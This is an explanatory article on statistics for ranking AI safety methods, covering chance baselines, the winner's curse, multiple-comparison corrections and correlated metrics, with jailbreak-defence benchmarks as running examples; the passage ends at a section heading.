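# Null baselines and chance controls when many AI safety methods are ranked at once

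## What does it mean for a safety method to win by chance?

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system less likely to cause harm. Examples include defences that block or rewrite dangerous requests to a language model, bias mitigations that reduce unequal treatment of groups of people, training recipes that change the model itself, and detectors that flag bad inputs and outputs. Researchers usually compare such methods by running many of them on the same test and ranking them by score. A method wins by chance when it tops the ranking without being better than its rivals, because the test happened to contain prompts that suited it or the model happened to give good answers on that run. This is more likely when there are many methods and few test items, as is often the case in safety research.

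### What a comparison looks like

The usual result is a table with one row per method and one column per metric. For example, *SoK* (2026), short for "systematisation of knowledge", surveys jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. Its security table has rows for 16 defences and one undefended model, and columns for the share of attacks that succeed, the overall accuracy and the share of harmless prompts that the system refuses. These figures are based on 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Another table gives results for the defences against nine kinds of attack, with only 50 prompts per cell, so a single prompt changes a cell by two percentage points.

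*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another survey of this type, ran nine defences and 20 attacks on 100 harmful queries. Of the earlier comparisons it lists, those that included defences tested between one and twelve. The largest tested its twelve in combination with 49 models, 19 attacks and four ways of judging the answers. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common safety datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often cut them down further, in one case to 40.

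Readers look for the best number in each column of a results table. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which researchers bold the top result without necessarily testing whether its lead is more than noise.

### Terms

The most common metric for defences is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts on which a model complies, so a lower rate is safer. A model that complies with 30 of 200 harmful prompts has an attack success rate of 15%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish this observed rate from the true rate, which is the probability that an attack succeeds across all prompts of the relevant kind. The test uses only a sample of those prompts, so the observed rate is an estimate of the true rate.

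The standard error measures how far an observed score typically lands from the true one. For items that a system either passes or fails, Miller gives it as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the observed score and n the number of items. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 42% to 58%. They add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because the model's own randomness adds to it.

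A random seed controls that randomness. It is a number that starts a program's stream of random choices, so the same seed repeats the same choices. A model may refuse a prompt with one seed and answer it with another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) set no seed and ran each prompt once, and it warns that its responses may differ on a second run.

A p-value is the probability, under a stated model of how the data arose, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 2.8% of the time, so 60 heads has a p-value of 0.028 under the fair-coin model. Writing for the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) stress in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that this is neither the probability that the coin is fair nor the probability that chance alone produced the result. They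 also warn that p-values can't be interpreted when someone chooses what to report by looking at the results and doesn't tell the reader. Picking the top row of a table and testing it as if it had been the only row is an example of this.

A false positive is a test result that indicates an effect where there is none, and researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of one per test. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, as *Parallel multiplicity and error discovery rate (EDR) in microarray experiments* defines it for genetics. With 20 independent tests at 5% each and no real effects, it is 64%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the positive results. If a screening procedure identifies ten defences as effective and on average one of them is not, the rate is 10%. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway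 ANOVA* recommends controlling the false discovery rate when the aim is to find candidates for stricter tests later. This misses fewer real effects than controlling the family-wise error rate but lets through more false positives.

### The chance floor and the winner's curse

People often confuse two questions about luck in a ranking. The first is what a system with no skill would score. This is the chance floor, which is 50% on yes/no questions. The second is what the top scorer among many equally good methods would score. That score will usually be higher than their true score, and the excess is called the winner's curse.

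Suppose ten people each toss a fair coin 100 times and count heads. The chance floor is 50, and each person can expect about 50, but the best of the ten can expect more. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculated the equivalent case of ten systems that guess at random on 100 yes/no questions, and the expected score of the best is 57.5%. Someone who compares that winner with the 50% floor will see a lead of seven or eight points and may well conclude that the winner does better than chance. The fair comparison is between the best of ten contenders and the best of ten guessers. Test size matters a great deal, because with 1,000 questions instead of 100, it would take more than 10,000 guessers before the best could expect 57.5%.

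If the coins are instead bent so that each lands heads 70% of the time, all ten tossers will almost certainly beat the floor of 50, which correctly distinguishes them from tossers with fair coins. The top tosser will still get around 77 heads, even though all ten coins are equally biased. Beating the floor therefore gives no information about the order within the group, which is what a ranking reports.

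Yauney and Mimno also measured how often the distinction changes a result's interpretation, though in general machine learning rather than safety. They let six language models try up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks and kept the best score each time. Of 288 best scores, 255 beat the ordinary chance floor, but 56 of those 255 fell short of the expected best score from the same number of random guessers.

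The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several companies estimate the value of the same oil field, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the value most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence that includes classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Statisticians also use the term "optimizer's curse" for choices among noisy estimates in general. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the effect for systems that generate several changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured gain. On average, that measured gain overstates the true gain.

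A related bias can arise with a single candidate if only good-looking results are kept. In an example from the same work, a change makes a system slightly worse, by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. Measurements of its effect are right on average when all of them are kept, but if developers accept the change only when it appears to help, the accepted measurements overstate its effect by about 1.5 standard deviations.

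### Kinds of control

A null baseline is a system or method that lacks, by design, the skill or effect being tested and is scored the same way as the real ones. The first five controls in this table are null baselines, while the last is applied to the results.

| Control | What researchers run | What it can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random agent | A system that picks its answers or actions at random | Guessing earns the score |
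| Constant answer | A system that gives every input the same reply, such as a refusal | One fixed reply earns the score, whatever the input |
| Do-nothing agent | A system that takes no action or hands in an empty result | The scoring gives credit for an untouched task |
| Randomised copy | The method with random values in place of its informative part, at the same size and with the same procedure | The procedure produces the effect without the information |
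| Frozen control | An unchanged model, put through the full evaluation again | Noise between runs accounts for the change |
| Reshuffled results | The real results with the method labels shuffled many times, and the best "method" picked after each shuffle | Picking the best of many creates a lead this large by itself |

Two defences in *SoK* scored the same as a program that answers "no" to every prompt would. Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned both had an attack success rate of 0% on the 200 harmful prompts, the best possible score, but they also refused all 250 harmless prompts.

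Randomised copies matter most in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In a 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, but it had tested many locations without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings in AI, where several popular methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes running the same analysis on a randomised network of the same design. Correcting for the number of tests removes the easy cases of false findings, but in the harder cases an effect is large relative to chance yet no larger than the effect in the randomised network.

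Only the reshuffled results address the winner's curse without modification, because only they repeat the step of picking the best method. Null baselines can also address it if researchers run as many copies as there are methods and compare the best copy with the best method, as Yauney and Mimno did with random guessers. Comparing 30 methods with a single random agent doesn't show whether the top method won by chance.

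### False winners without luck

A method can also come first because the test is weak or measures the wrong thing. Such a test lacks construct validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) describes as whether an evaluation measures the concept it is supposed to measure.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, both with a true attack success rate of 50%. An automatic judge, a program that decides whether each answer was harmful, classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Their figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second system it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The expected measured attack success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. Using more prompts would not help, because it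 would shrink the standard errors without correcting the scores. Reshuffling would not help either, because it would correctly show that the gap is too large to be due to luck, even though the systems are equally safe.

Errors of this size occur in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate a request into a little-used language. The average success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked for keywords and 2.7% when the judge was a language model with detailed instructions. Model judges can also be unreliable. In a human audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that they did no better than chance on average under adversarial conditions. Hong and colleagues point out that a low attack success rate may mean only that the model failed to carry out a garbled request, not that it is safe. A constant-answer control will expose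 a metric that rewards blanket refusal, but no control for chance detects a judge that misclassifies one method's outputs more often than another's.

### The running example

In a hypothetical table of 24 defences, every defence has a true attack success rate of 20%, and researchers score each on 100 prompts. The judge makes no mistakes, so any differences between the observed rates come from luck. We also assume for now that the scores are independent, as if researchers had drawn separate prompts for each defence.

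The imagined table has more defences than the comparisons above, but 100 prompts is an ordinary test size. Treating the defences as exactly equal is a simplification, though near-ties do occur. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared safeguards with 300 attack attempts per cell. The undefended system had an attack success rate of 74%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 79%, and five of the six safeguards other than a dedicated guard model had rates inside that interval. The guard model reduced the rate to 3%, a difference that is clear without a statistical test. No defence in the imagined table stands out like that, so whichever one ranks first is a false winner.

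## How large a lead can chance give the best of many equal methods?

If the methods' scores are independent, basic probability gives both the chance that at least one of K equal methods passes a test by luck and the expected score of the luckiest one. In the running example, K is 24, every defence has a true attack success rate of 20%, and each score comes from 100 prompts.

### The chance of at least one false positive

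Suppose the undefended model also has an attack success rate of exactly 20%, and researchers test whether each defence does better than that. They accept a risk α of a false positive in each test. Since no defence is really better, a single test correctly comes out negative with probability 1 − α. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all K tests come out negative with probability (1 − α)^K. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

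1 − (1 − α)^K

*Beyond the one-way ANOVA for 'omics data*, a guide for biologists, gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive in ten tests at the 5% level. For the 24 defences, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%.

The exact figure is slightly lower because the number of successful attacks must be a whole number. A defence with a true rate of 20% has a 4.7% chance of letting through 13 or fewer of 100 attacks, and an 8.0% chance of letting through 14 or fewer. The cutoff for a 5% test is therefore 13, and using 4.7% instead of 5% in the formula gives 68%.

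The formula also works for other scores. The chance that one defence lets through 12 attacks or fewer is 2.5%, and the chance that at least one of 24 does so is 46%. In nearly half of such tables, a defence with no effect would appear to cut the attack success rate from 20% to 12% or less.

Published research often leaves this much room for chance. *Hypothetico‐Deductive Reasoning in Direct Oral Anticoagulant Trial Meta‐Analyses* applied the formula to meta-analyses of trials of blood-thinning drugs. The median meta-analysis ran ten tests, which gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive if none of the tested effects exists. The largest ran 67, which gives 97%. Only two of the meta-analyses described any way of managing this risk. According to the study, these percentages are not the probability that a published conclusion is false. In real research, some of the tested effects usually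 do exist.

### The expected score of the best

Each observed score is the true score plus an error. On a test with many items, the errors roughly follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the standard error σ. If the methods all have the same true score, the winner is the one whose error happened to be most favorable.

A short argument gives an upper bound on the average value of the largest error. Let X₁ to X_K be the K errors, M the largest of them, and s any positive number.

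1. The quantity e^(sM) is one of the K positive numbers e^(sX₁) to e^(sX_K), so it can't exceed their sum.
2. For a normal error, the average of e^(sX) is e^(s²σ²/2). The average of e^(sM) is therefore at most K·e^(s²σ²/2).
3. The exponential curve bends upwards, so e raised to the average of sM is no larger than the average of e^(sM).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by s shows that the average of M is at most (ln K)/s + sσ²/2.
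5. This expression is smallest when s = √(2 ln K)/σ, and its value there is σ√(2 ln K).

Nobel (2023) gives this bound in *Gaussian Extreme Values* and notes that it holds even if the errors are not independent. Correlated errors can therefore shrink the expected lead but can't push it above σ√(2 ln K). For attack success rates, where lower is better, the same argument applies to the most negative error.

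Researchers often treat the bound, √(2 ln K), as the expected value, but it is too high for tables of ordinary size. For 24 methods it is 2.52 standard errors. The standard error in the running example is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points, so treating the bound as the expected value would give the best defence a lead of about 10 points and a score of about 10%. The true expected lead is a good deal smaller. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, used numerical integration to calculate an expected value of 2.25 standard errors for 50 draws, where the bound is 2.80. Even for a billion draws the bound is nearly 6% too high. They recommend against using it as an approximation "unless n is fantastically large", where n is the number of draws. The overshoot is worst when there are few candidates. For four, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement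 Loops* gives a true value of 1.03 and an approximate value of 1.67.

DasGupta and colleagues suggest a better shortcut that is also easier to picture. The expected best of K is close to the score that a single method would beat with probability 0.56/K. For 24 methods that probability is 2.3%, which corresponds to 1.99 standard errors. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values for up to 200 draws, and the value for 24 is 1.95. With a standard error of 4 points, this gives a lead of 7.8 points, so the best of the 24 defences should score about 12%.

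The usual error bars don't account for this. If the winner scores 12%, its standard error is 3.2 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 18%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. The interval would be reasonable for a defence chosen before the test, but the winner's interval lies entirely below the true rate whenever its score is 13% or lower, which happens in 68% of such tables.

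### The maximum random baseline

The bell curve only approximates scores that count how many items a system passes. In 2024, Yauney and Mimno published an exact calculation for the best of several random guessers, which they called the maximum random baseline. They designed it for researchers who put a few worked examples into a language model's prompt, try many versions of the prompt on one small set of questions, and report the best score.

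Someone who guesses independently on n questions with m possible answers each has a 1/m chance of getting each one right, so the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer right. The best of t independent guessers gets k or fewer right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)^t. The probability that the best gets exactly k right is therefore F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t. The expected best accuracy is the sum of each possible k times its probability, divided by n.

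Suppose a test has two yes/no questions. A guesser gets none right with probability 1/4 and at most one right with probability 3/4. For the best of three guessers, the probabilities of zero, one and two correct answers are 1/64, 26/64 and 37/64. The expected number is 100/64, or about 1.56 out of 2. The best-of-three baseline is therefore about 78%, compared with the ordinary chance floor of 50%.

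With a single guesser, the two baselines are the same. The stronger baseline rises with the number of guessers, quickly at first and then more slowly, and falls towards the chance floor as the number of questions grows. Yauney and Mimno also give the probability that the best of t guessers matches or beats a given score. If one guesser does so with probability p, the best of t does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t, the same formula as for at least one false positive.

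In Yauney and Mimno's main experiment, 22% of the best scores above the chance floor fell short of the stronger baseline. Four of the 16 tasks accounted for 44 of these 56 cases, and eight tasks had none. The experiment was also hard by design, with small models compressed to save memory and at most 200 questions per task. When Yauney and Mimno applied the baseline to results that other teams had published, a smaller share fell short. In one study with ten prompts per task, the shares were 3.3% and 6.0% on two groups of tasks. In another, with 320 prompt formats and 1,000 questions per task, the share was 9.8%. A rate of 22% is therefore possible when models are weak, tests are small and there are many tries, but it is not typical of the field.

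They also tested the baseline on fresh questions. They randomly divided each task's questions 100 times, chose the best of 200 prompts on three quarters of them, and scored that prompt on the rest. The chosen prompt beat the chance floor on the fresh questions 73% of the time. Whether it had beaten the ordinary floor correctly predicted this 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the stronger baseline. But the ordinary floor produced many false positives, prompts that looked good and then failed on fresh questions. The stronger baseline produced fewer, so it is the better choice when avoiding false winners matters most.

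No later paper seems to have adopted the maximum random baseline by name. One obstacle is that it requires the number of tries, which authors often leave out. In a random sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that stated they reported the best of several scores, and only one gave the number of tries. Several papers from 2026 make similar corrections, but they use the bell curve or resample the test items.

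### More methods or more prompts

The exact calculation also works for the running example, with 20% in place of the guessing rate and the lowest count in place of the highest. The expected best score of the 24 defences is 12.6%, slightly higher than the 12.2% from the bell curve, because a binomial distribution with a 20% rate has a shorter tail on the low side. The table repeats the calculation for 8 and 150 defences and for 400 prompts, with every true rate still at 20%.

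| | 8 defences | 24 defences | 150 defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | 1.42 | 1.95 | 2.65 |
| Approximate lead, √(2 ln K) | 2.04 | 2.52 | 3.17 |
| Expected best score, 100 prompts | 14.5% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Expected best score, 400 prompts | 17.2% | 16.2% | 14.9% |
| Chance that at least one scores 12% or less, 100 prompts | 19% | 46% | 98% |
| Chance that at least one scores 12% or less, 400 prompts | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
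| Chance of at least one false positive in tests at the 5% level | 34% | 71% | over 99.9% |

The number of prompts matters more than the number of methods. Going from 8 defences to 150 less than doubles the expected lead, while going from 100 prompts to 400 roughly halves it. The best of 150 equal defences on 400 prompts leads by about 5.1 points, slightly less than the best of 8 on 100 prompts.

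Extra prompts shrink the lead that chance can give a false winner, but they don't lower the chance of a false positive. A 5% test has a 5% risk at any sample size, so 24 tests on 400 prompts are still 71% likely to produce at least one false positive.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, turn the square-root relationship into a rule for planning a test. Halving the expected inflation of the top score takes four times as many items. By this rule, bringing the winner's expected advantage below one percentage point in the running example would take about 6,100 prompts.

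Xu and colleagues also estimated the inflation of the top score on 14 real leaderboards, which rank language models on general abilities, not safety. Their estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the estimate is 0.9 points. If all 173 entries were equally good and their scores independent, the expected inflation at the leaders' score of 79.2% would be nearly 5 points. The estimate is much smaller because few entries are close enough to the top to win by chance (Xu and colleagues place 13 in the leading group), and because entries that fail on the same tasks have partly correlated chance errors.

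The winner's curse remains even when methods really differ, though the calculation changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for candidates whose true quality also follows a bell curve. In the simplest case, with independent errors, the best candidate's lead over the average is split between real quality and luck in proportion to the variances of the true scores and the noise. Suppose the true rates of the 24 defences varied around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, as large as the noise. The observed scores would then have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the best would score about 9%. Half of its 11-point lead would be real, so its true rate would be about 14.5%. Its score would still be 5.5 points better than its true rate, compared with 7.8 points when all the defences are equal.

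The same paper measured the inflation in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. The final version's score on those questions exceeded its accuracy on 600 separate ones by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Sixteen times as many questions should shrink the noise to a quarter, and the gap between the scores shrank by at least that much. The expected-best formula can't predict these gaps directly because the loops reused the same questions in every round.

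### An application in suicide-risk assessment

In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) used the expected-best calculation to set stricter rules for changes picked from many candidates. They built a system that reads social media posts and predicts the level of suicide risk, the words that indicate it and the clinical factors involved. They had 1,635 labelled posts from only 153 authors, and they tested 31 standard techniques for improving such systems. Two changes had looked better in their own tests but then lost 0.026 and 0.029 on the public leaderboard, where scores run from 0 to 1, so they worked out how much of a gain could be noise.

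To compare two versions of the system, they scored both on the same posts, recorded the difference, and repeated this on 50 random groups of authors. The differences had a spread of about 0.007, from which they calculated that choosing the best of 8 equally good changes would inflate its apparent gain by 0.007 × √(2 ln 8), or about 0.014. This was as large as many of the gains they were looking for. They treated the figure as an upper limit, since their candidates were correlated and their random groups overlapped. It is also high because √(2 ln 8) is 2.04, while the exact constant for eight draws is 1.42, which gives an inflation of about 0.010.

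They normally accepted a change if it won on at least 80% of the random groups, but they required 90% for a change chosen from a large set of candidates. Both thresholds are conventions they fixed before the comparisons. They did not derive the 90% from the 0.014, so the calculation justifies a stricter rule but does not determine how strict it should be.

In one of Shelat and colleagues' results, a training method that gives more weight to rare categories gained 0.0084 and won on 89% of the groups. They accepted the result because they had specified the comparison in advance. If they had instead picked the method as the best of eight candidates, it would have missed the 90% threshold, and its gain would have been smaller than the 0.010 expected from chance alone.

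Focal loss, a training method that concentrates on difficult examples, also failed in the way the winner's curse predicts. Only one of the six settings tested beat the standard method, by 0.7904 to 0.7771. When rerun with two new random seeds, that setting scored 0.7710 and 0.7431, both below the standard method's score.

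## What changes when the methods and the metrics are correlated?

So far, each of the 24 defences in the running example has had its own 100 prompts. Real comparisons usually test every method on the same prompts and often report several metrics. Correlation between methods shrinks the lead that the best-scoring method is expected to have by chance. Correlation between metrics doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it concentrates them in a few methods, and a chance result looks more convincing when it appears on several metrics.

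### Methods tested on the same prompts

If a test set happens to contain unusually effective attacks, all the defences will look worse than they are. A simple model captures this by splitting each method's chance error into a shared part and a part of its own:

error of method i = σ × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ)

Here σ is the standard error, Z is the luck that all methods share, and εᵢ is the luck of method i alone. Z and the εᵢ are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between any two methods' errors is then ρ, and each method's standard error is σ regardless of ρ.

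Shared luck raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. Among equally good methods, the winner is the one with the best luck of its own. The model multiplies that individual luck by √(1 − ρ), so the winner's expected lead over the group's average shrinks by the same factor. With ρ = 0.5, the lead falls from about 7.8 points to about 5.5, so the best of the 24 defences should score about 14.5% instead of 12%. Shared luck still matters when comparing the table with results from another test set, because it typically shifts all 24 scores by about 3 points.

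A correlation of 0.5 requires a lot of overlap. A prompt that gets past one defence must get past another 60% of the time, compared with 20% if their failures were unrelated. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated language models, since models tend to agree on which questions are hard. The best measurements here come from image recognition. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, while independent errors would have given 62%. For models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.6. Mania and colleagues calculated that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models before chance is likely to mislead them.

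The overlap also makes it easier to tell two defences apart. In the running example, the standard error of the difference between two defences falls from 5.7 points if their errors are independent to 4 points if ρ is 0.5. Researchers get this benefit only if they compare the defences prompt by prompt, as Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend.

### Comparisons with a shared control

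Even if the defences' errors are independent, their measured improvements are correlated when researchers compare them all with the same undefended model. Suppose the undefended model has a true attack success rate of 20% but scores 24% by chance. Every defence then appears 4 points more effective than it is. If the undefended model is tested on as many prompts as each defence, half the variance of each measured improvement comes from the undefended model, and the correlation between any two improvements is 0.5. Running every model on the same prompts cancels the chance error they all share, Z, but not the undefended model's own chance error.

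Clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group have the same problem. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, note that sharing a control lowers the family-wise error rate but makes further errors more likely once one has occurred. With only two treatments, the reduction is tiny. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives an example in which two comparisons share 134 of their 234 control patients. The correlation between the comparisons is 0.286, and the family-wise error rate is 4.77%, compared with 4.94% for two separate trials.

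With 24 defences, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level from 71% to about 37%. The average number of false positives is still 1.2, so when there are any, there are 3.3 on average instead of 1.7. If three defences all beat the undefended model, the cause may therefore be one unlucky run of that model.

### Several metrics for each method

Suppose the researchers score the 24 defences on six metrics and test each one at the 5% level. To isolate the effect of the metrics, assume again that the defences' errors are independent and that no defence has any effect. The 144 tests produce 7.2 false positives on average, whether or not the metrics are correlated, because each test adds 0.05 to the average regardless of the others. Correlation does change where the false positives fall, as this table shows for normally distributed errors.

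| | Independent metrics | Correlation of 0.8 | Perfect correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of false positives | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Average number of defences with at least one | 6.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Chance that some defence has three or more | 5% | 68% | 71% |
| Chance that some defence has all six | under 0.0001% | 20% | 71% |

When the six metrics are independent, an ineffective defence rarely seems to help on three of them by chance. If the metrics have a correlation of 0.8, two tables in three contain such a defence, and one in five contains an ineffective defence that seems to help on all six.

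Metrics calculated from the same answers are likely to have highly correlated errors. For example, researchers might report the attack success rate according to each of two judges, along with an average harmfulness score. If a defence was lucky with its 100 prompts, it will probably do well on all three. These results are close to one measurement reported three times, though a reader could mistake them for independent confirmation.

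### The effective number of comparisons

The effective number of comparisons is the number of independent comparisons that would give chance as much room as the correlated ones actually made. It comes from solving the formula for the family-wise error rate for the number of tests:

effective number = ln(1 − family-wise error rate) / ln(1 − α)

When one defence is tested on six metrics with a correlation of 0.8, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 12.6%, the same as for about 2.6 independent tests. This effective number of tests adds up across independent groups that use the same threshold, so the full table of 144 tests has an effective number of about 63.

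In practice, researchers don't know the family-wise error rate in advance. Geneticists, who test thousands of correlated markers, often estimate the effective number from the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between all pairs of tests. The eigenvalues of this matrix describe how the total variation divides among independent directions. For M tests they add up to M. If the tests are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, and if the tests are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is M and the rest are 0. The Cheverud–Nyholt method uses the variance of the eigenvalues to interpolate between these extremes:

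effective number ≈ 1 + (M − 1) × (1 − variance of eigenvalues / M)

For the six metrics, one eigenvalue is 5 and the other five are 0.2. The eigenvalues have a variance of 3.84, so the estimate is 1 + 5 × (1 − 0.64), or 2.8, close to the correct 2.6. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) applies the same formula to online experiments.

The estimate isn't always this accurate. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled*, compared several such methods on 1,000 real genetic markers. Numerical integration put the effective number of tests at 702, while the estimates ranged from 397 to 994. The lowest estimate would have allowed a family-wise error rate of 8.3% instead of the intended 5%.

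The effective number of tests also depends on how strict the tests are. For 24 defences with a correlation of 0.5, it is about 9 when each test has a 5% threshold, but 14 or 15 at the stricter threshold that keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) finds the threshold without a correlation matrix, by shuffling the data's labels 1,000 times.

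### A study of prompt selection

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint from August, measured how much correlation matters when people try many prompts and keep the best. It used ordinary language tasks, not safety tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), separating subjective from objective sentences (Subj) and sorting news by topic (AG News). It tested two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For four combinations of task and model, the study recorded which questions each candidate prompt got right, so the selection could be repeated many times, with 1 to 100 candidates and 20 to 200 questions, without running the models again.

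The more candidates there were, the more the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy. The excess was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, and it reached 8.8 percentage points for the best of 100 prompts on 100 questions from Subj.

The full pools held 105 to 111 candidates but behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Two estimates gave this range, one based on the eigenvalues of the candidates' results and the other on how many independent candidates would produce the observed gap. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, prompts that a language model had written from scratch were the most redundant. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of their count, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations of existing ones.

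These counts are good evidence of heavy redundancy, but they aren't exact enough to use in other formulas. The standard error on 100 right-or-wrong questions is at most 5 points, so it would take about 16 equally good, independent candidates to produce an excess of 8.8 points. Part of the discrepancy may come from the participation ratio, an eigenvalue measure that tends to give low counts. For 24 defences with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 3.6, but the winner's expected lead is the same as for seven or eight independent defences.

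The study then compared six ways of reporting the winner's score:

- leaving it uncorrected
- using a simple split of the questions
- subtracting a correction based on the raw number of candidates
- subtracting one based on the effective number
- cross-fitting, which repeatedly selects on some questions and scores on others
- estimating the excess by resampling

The correction based on the effective number matched or beat every other method on mean squared error. The correction based on the raw count did worse than no correction.

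Treating correlated candidates as independent can overcorrect the winner's score. As a rough example, with a standard error of 4 points, the bound of √(2 ln K) standard errors is about 12 points for K = 105 independent candidates. If the candidates behave like 3.5 independent ones, the winner's score is only about 4 points too high. Subtracting 12 makes it about 8 points too low, which is about twice the original error.

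The study also checked its method against live runs of EvoPromptGA, a program that evolves prompts over several rounds. Resampling the stored results reproduced the measured excess on all three tasks, within a 90% prediction band. On tasks where accuracy was near its ceiling, it was best to use almost all of a fixed budget on more questions. Where there was more room to improve, trying more prompts still helped despite the redundancy.

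### What safety metrics have in common

Metrics can also agree because they measure the same underlying trait. This correlation reflects real differences between models, not chance, but it still leaves less separate evidence in a table. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often that trait is general capability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those scores, and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

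Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Developers can raise such scores just by training a larger model, and Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". However, resistance to three kinds of jailbreak was negatively correlated with capability (−0.28 to −0.43), and more capable models were more sycophantic.

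Later work partly supports this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. *PropensityBench* (2025), however, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety in its agent tasks. Correlations between safety benchmarks can also be unstable when there are few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks, measured on seven models, vanished when the comparison was extended to 18.

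Safety benchmarks can also be correlated for reasons other than capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that three factors explained 77% of the variation between models on eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both were negatively correlated with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that refuses more will tend to score higher on the first two and lower on the third. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks also ranked models similarly when a language model judged free-text answers. Sharing this format predicted similar rankings better than testing the same concept did.

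These correlations describe differences between models, and they may be weaker among defences applied to one model, because the underlying capability is then mostly fixed. For example, according to Ren and colleagues, the Brier score, a common metric for calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), mostly tracks accuracy across models but may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

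How much a second metric adds depends on what it shares with the first. If a defence wins on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a lucky draw of prompts is a less likely explanation, because the two benchmarks use different prompts. But the two wins still show only that the defence makes the model refuse more. If both metrics are computed from the same answers, the second win also does little to rule out luck. One remedy is to merge correlated metrics. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) averaged the three jailbreak benchmarks from Ren and colleagues' data into a single score because they were so clearly correlated.

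## What do random, constant and do-nothing systems score?

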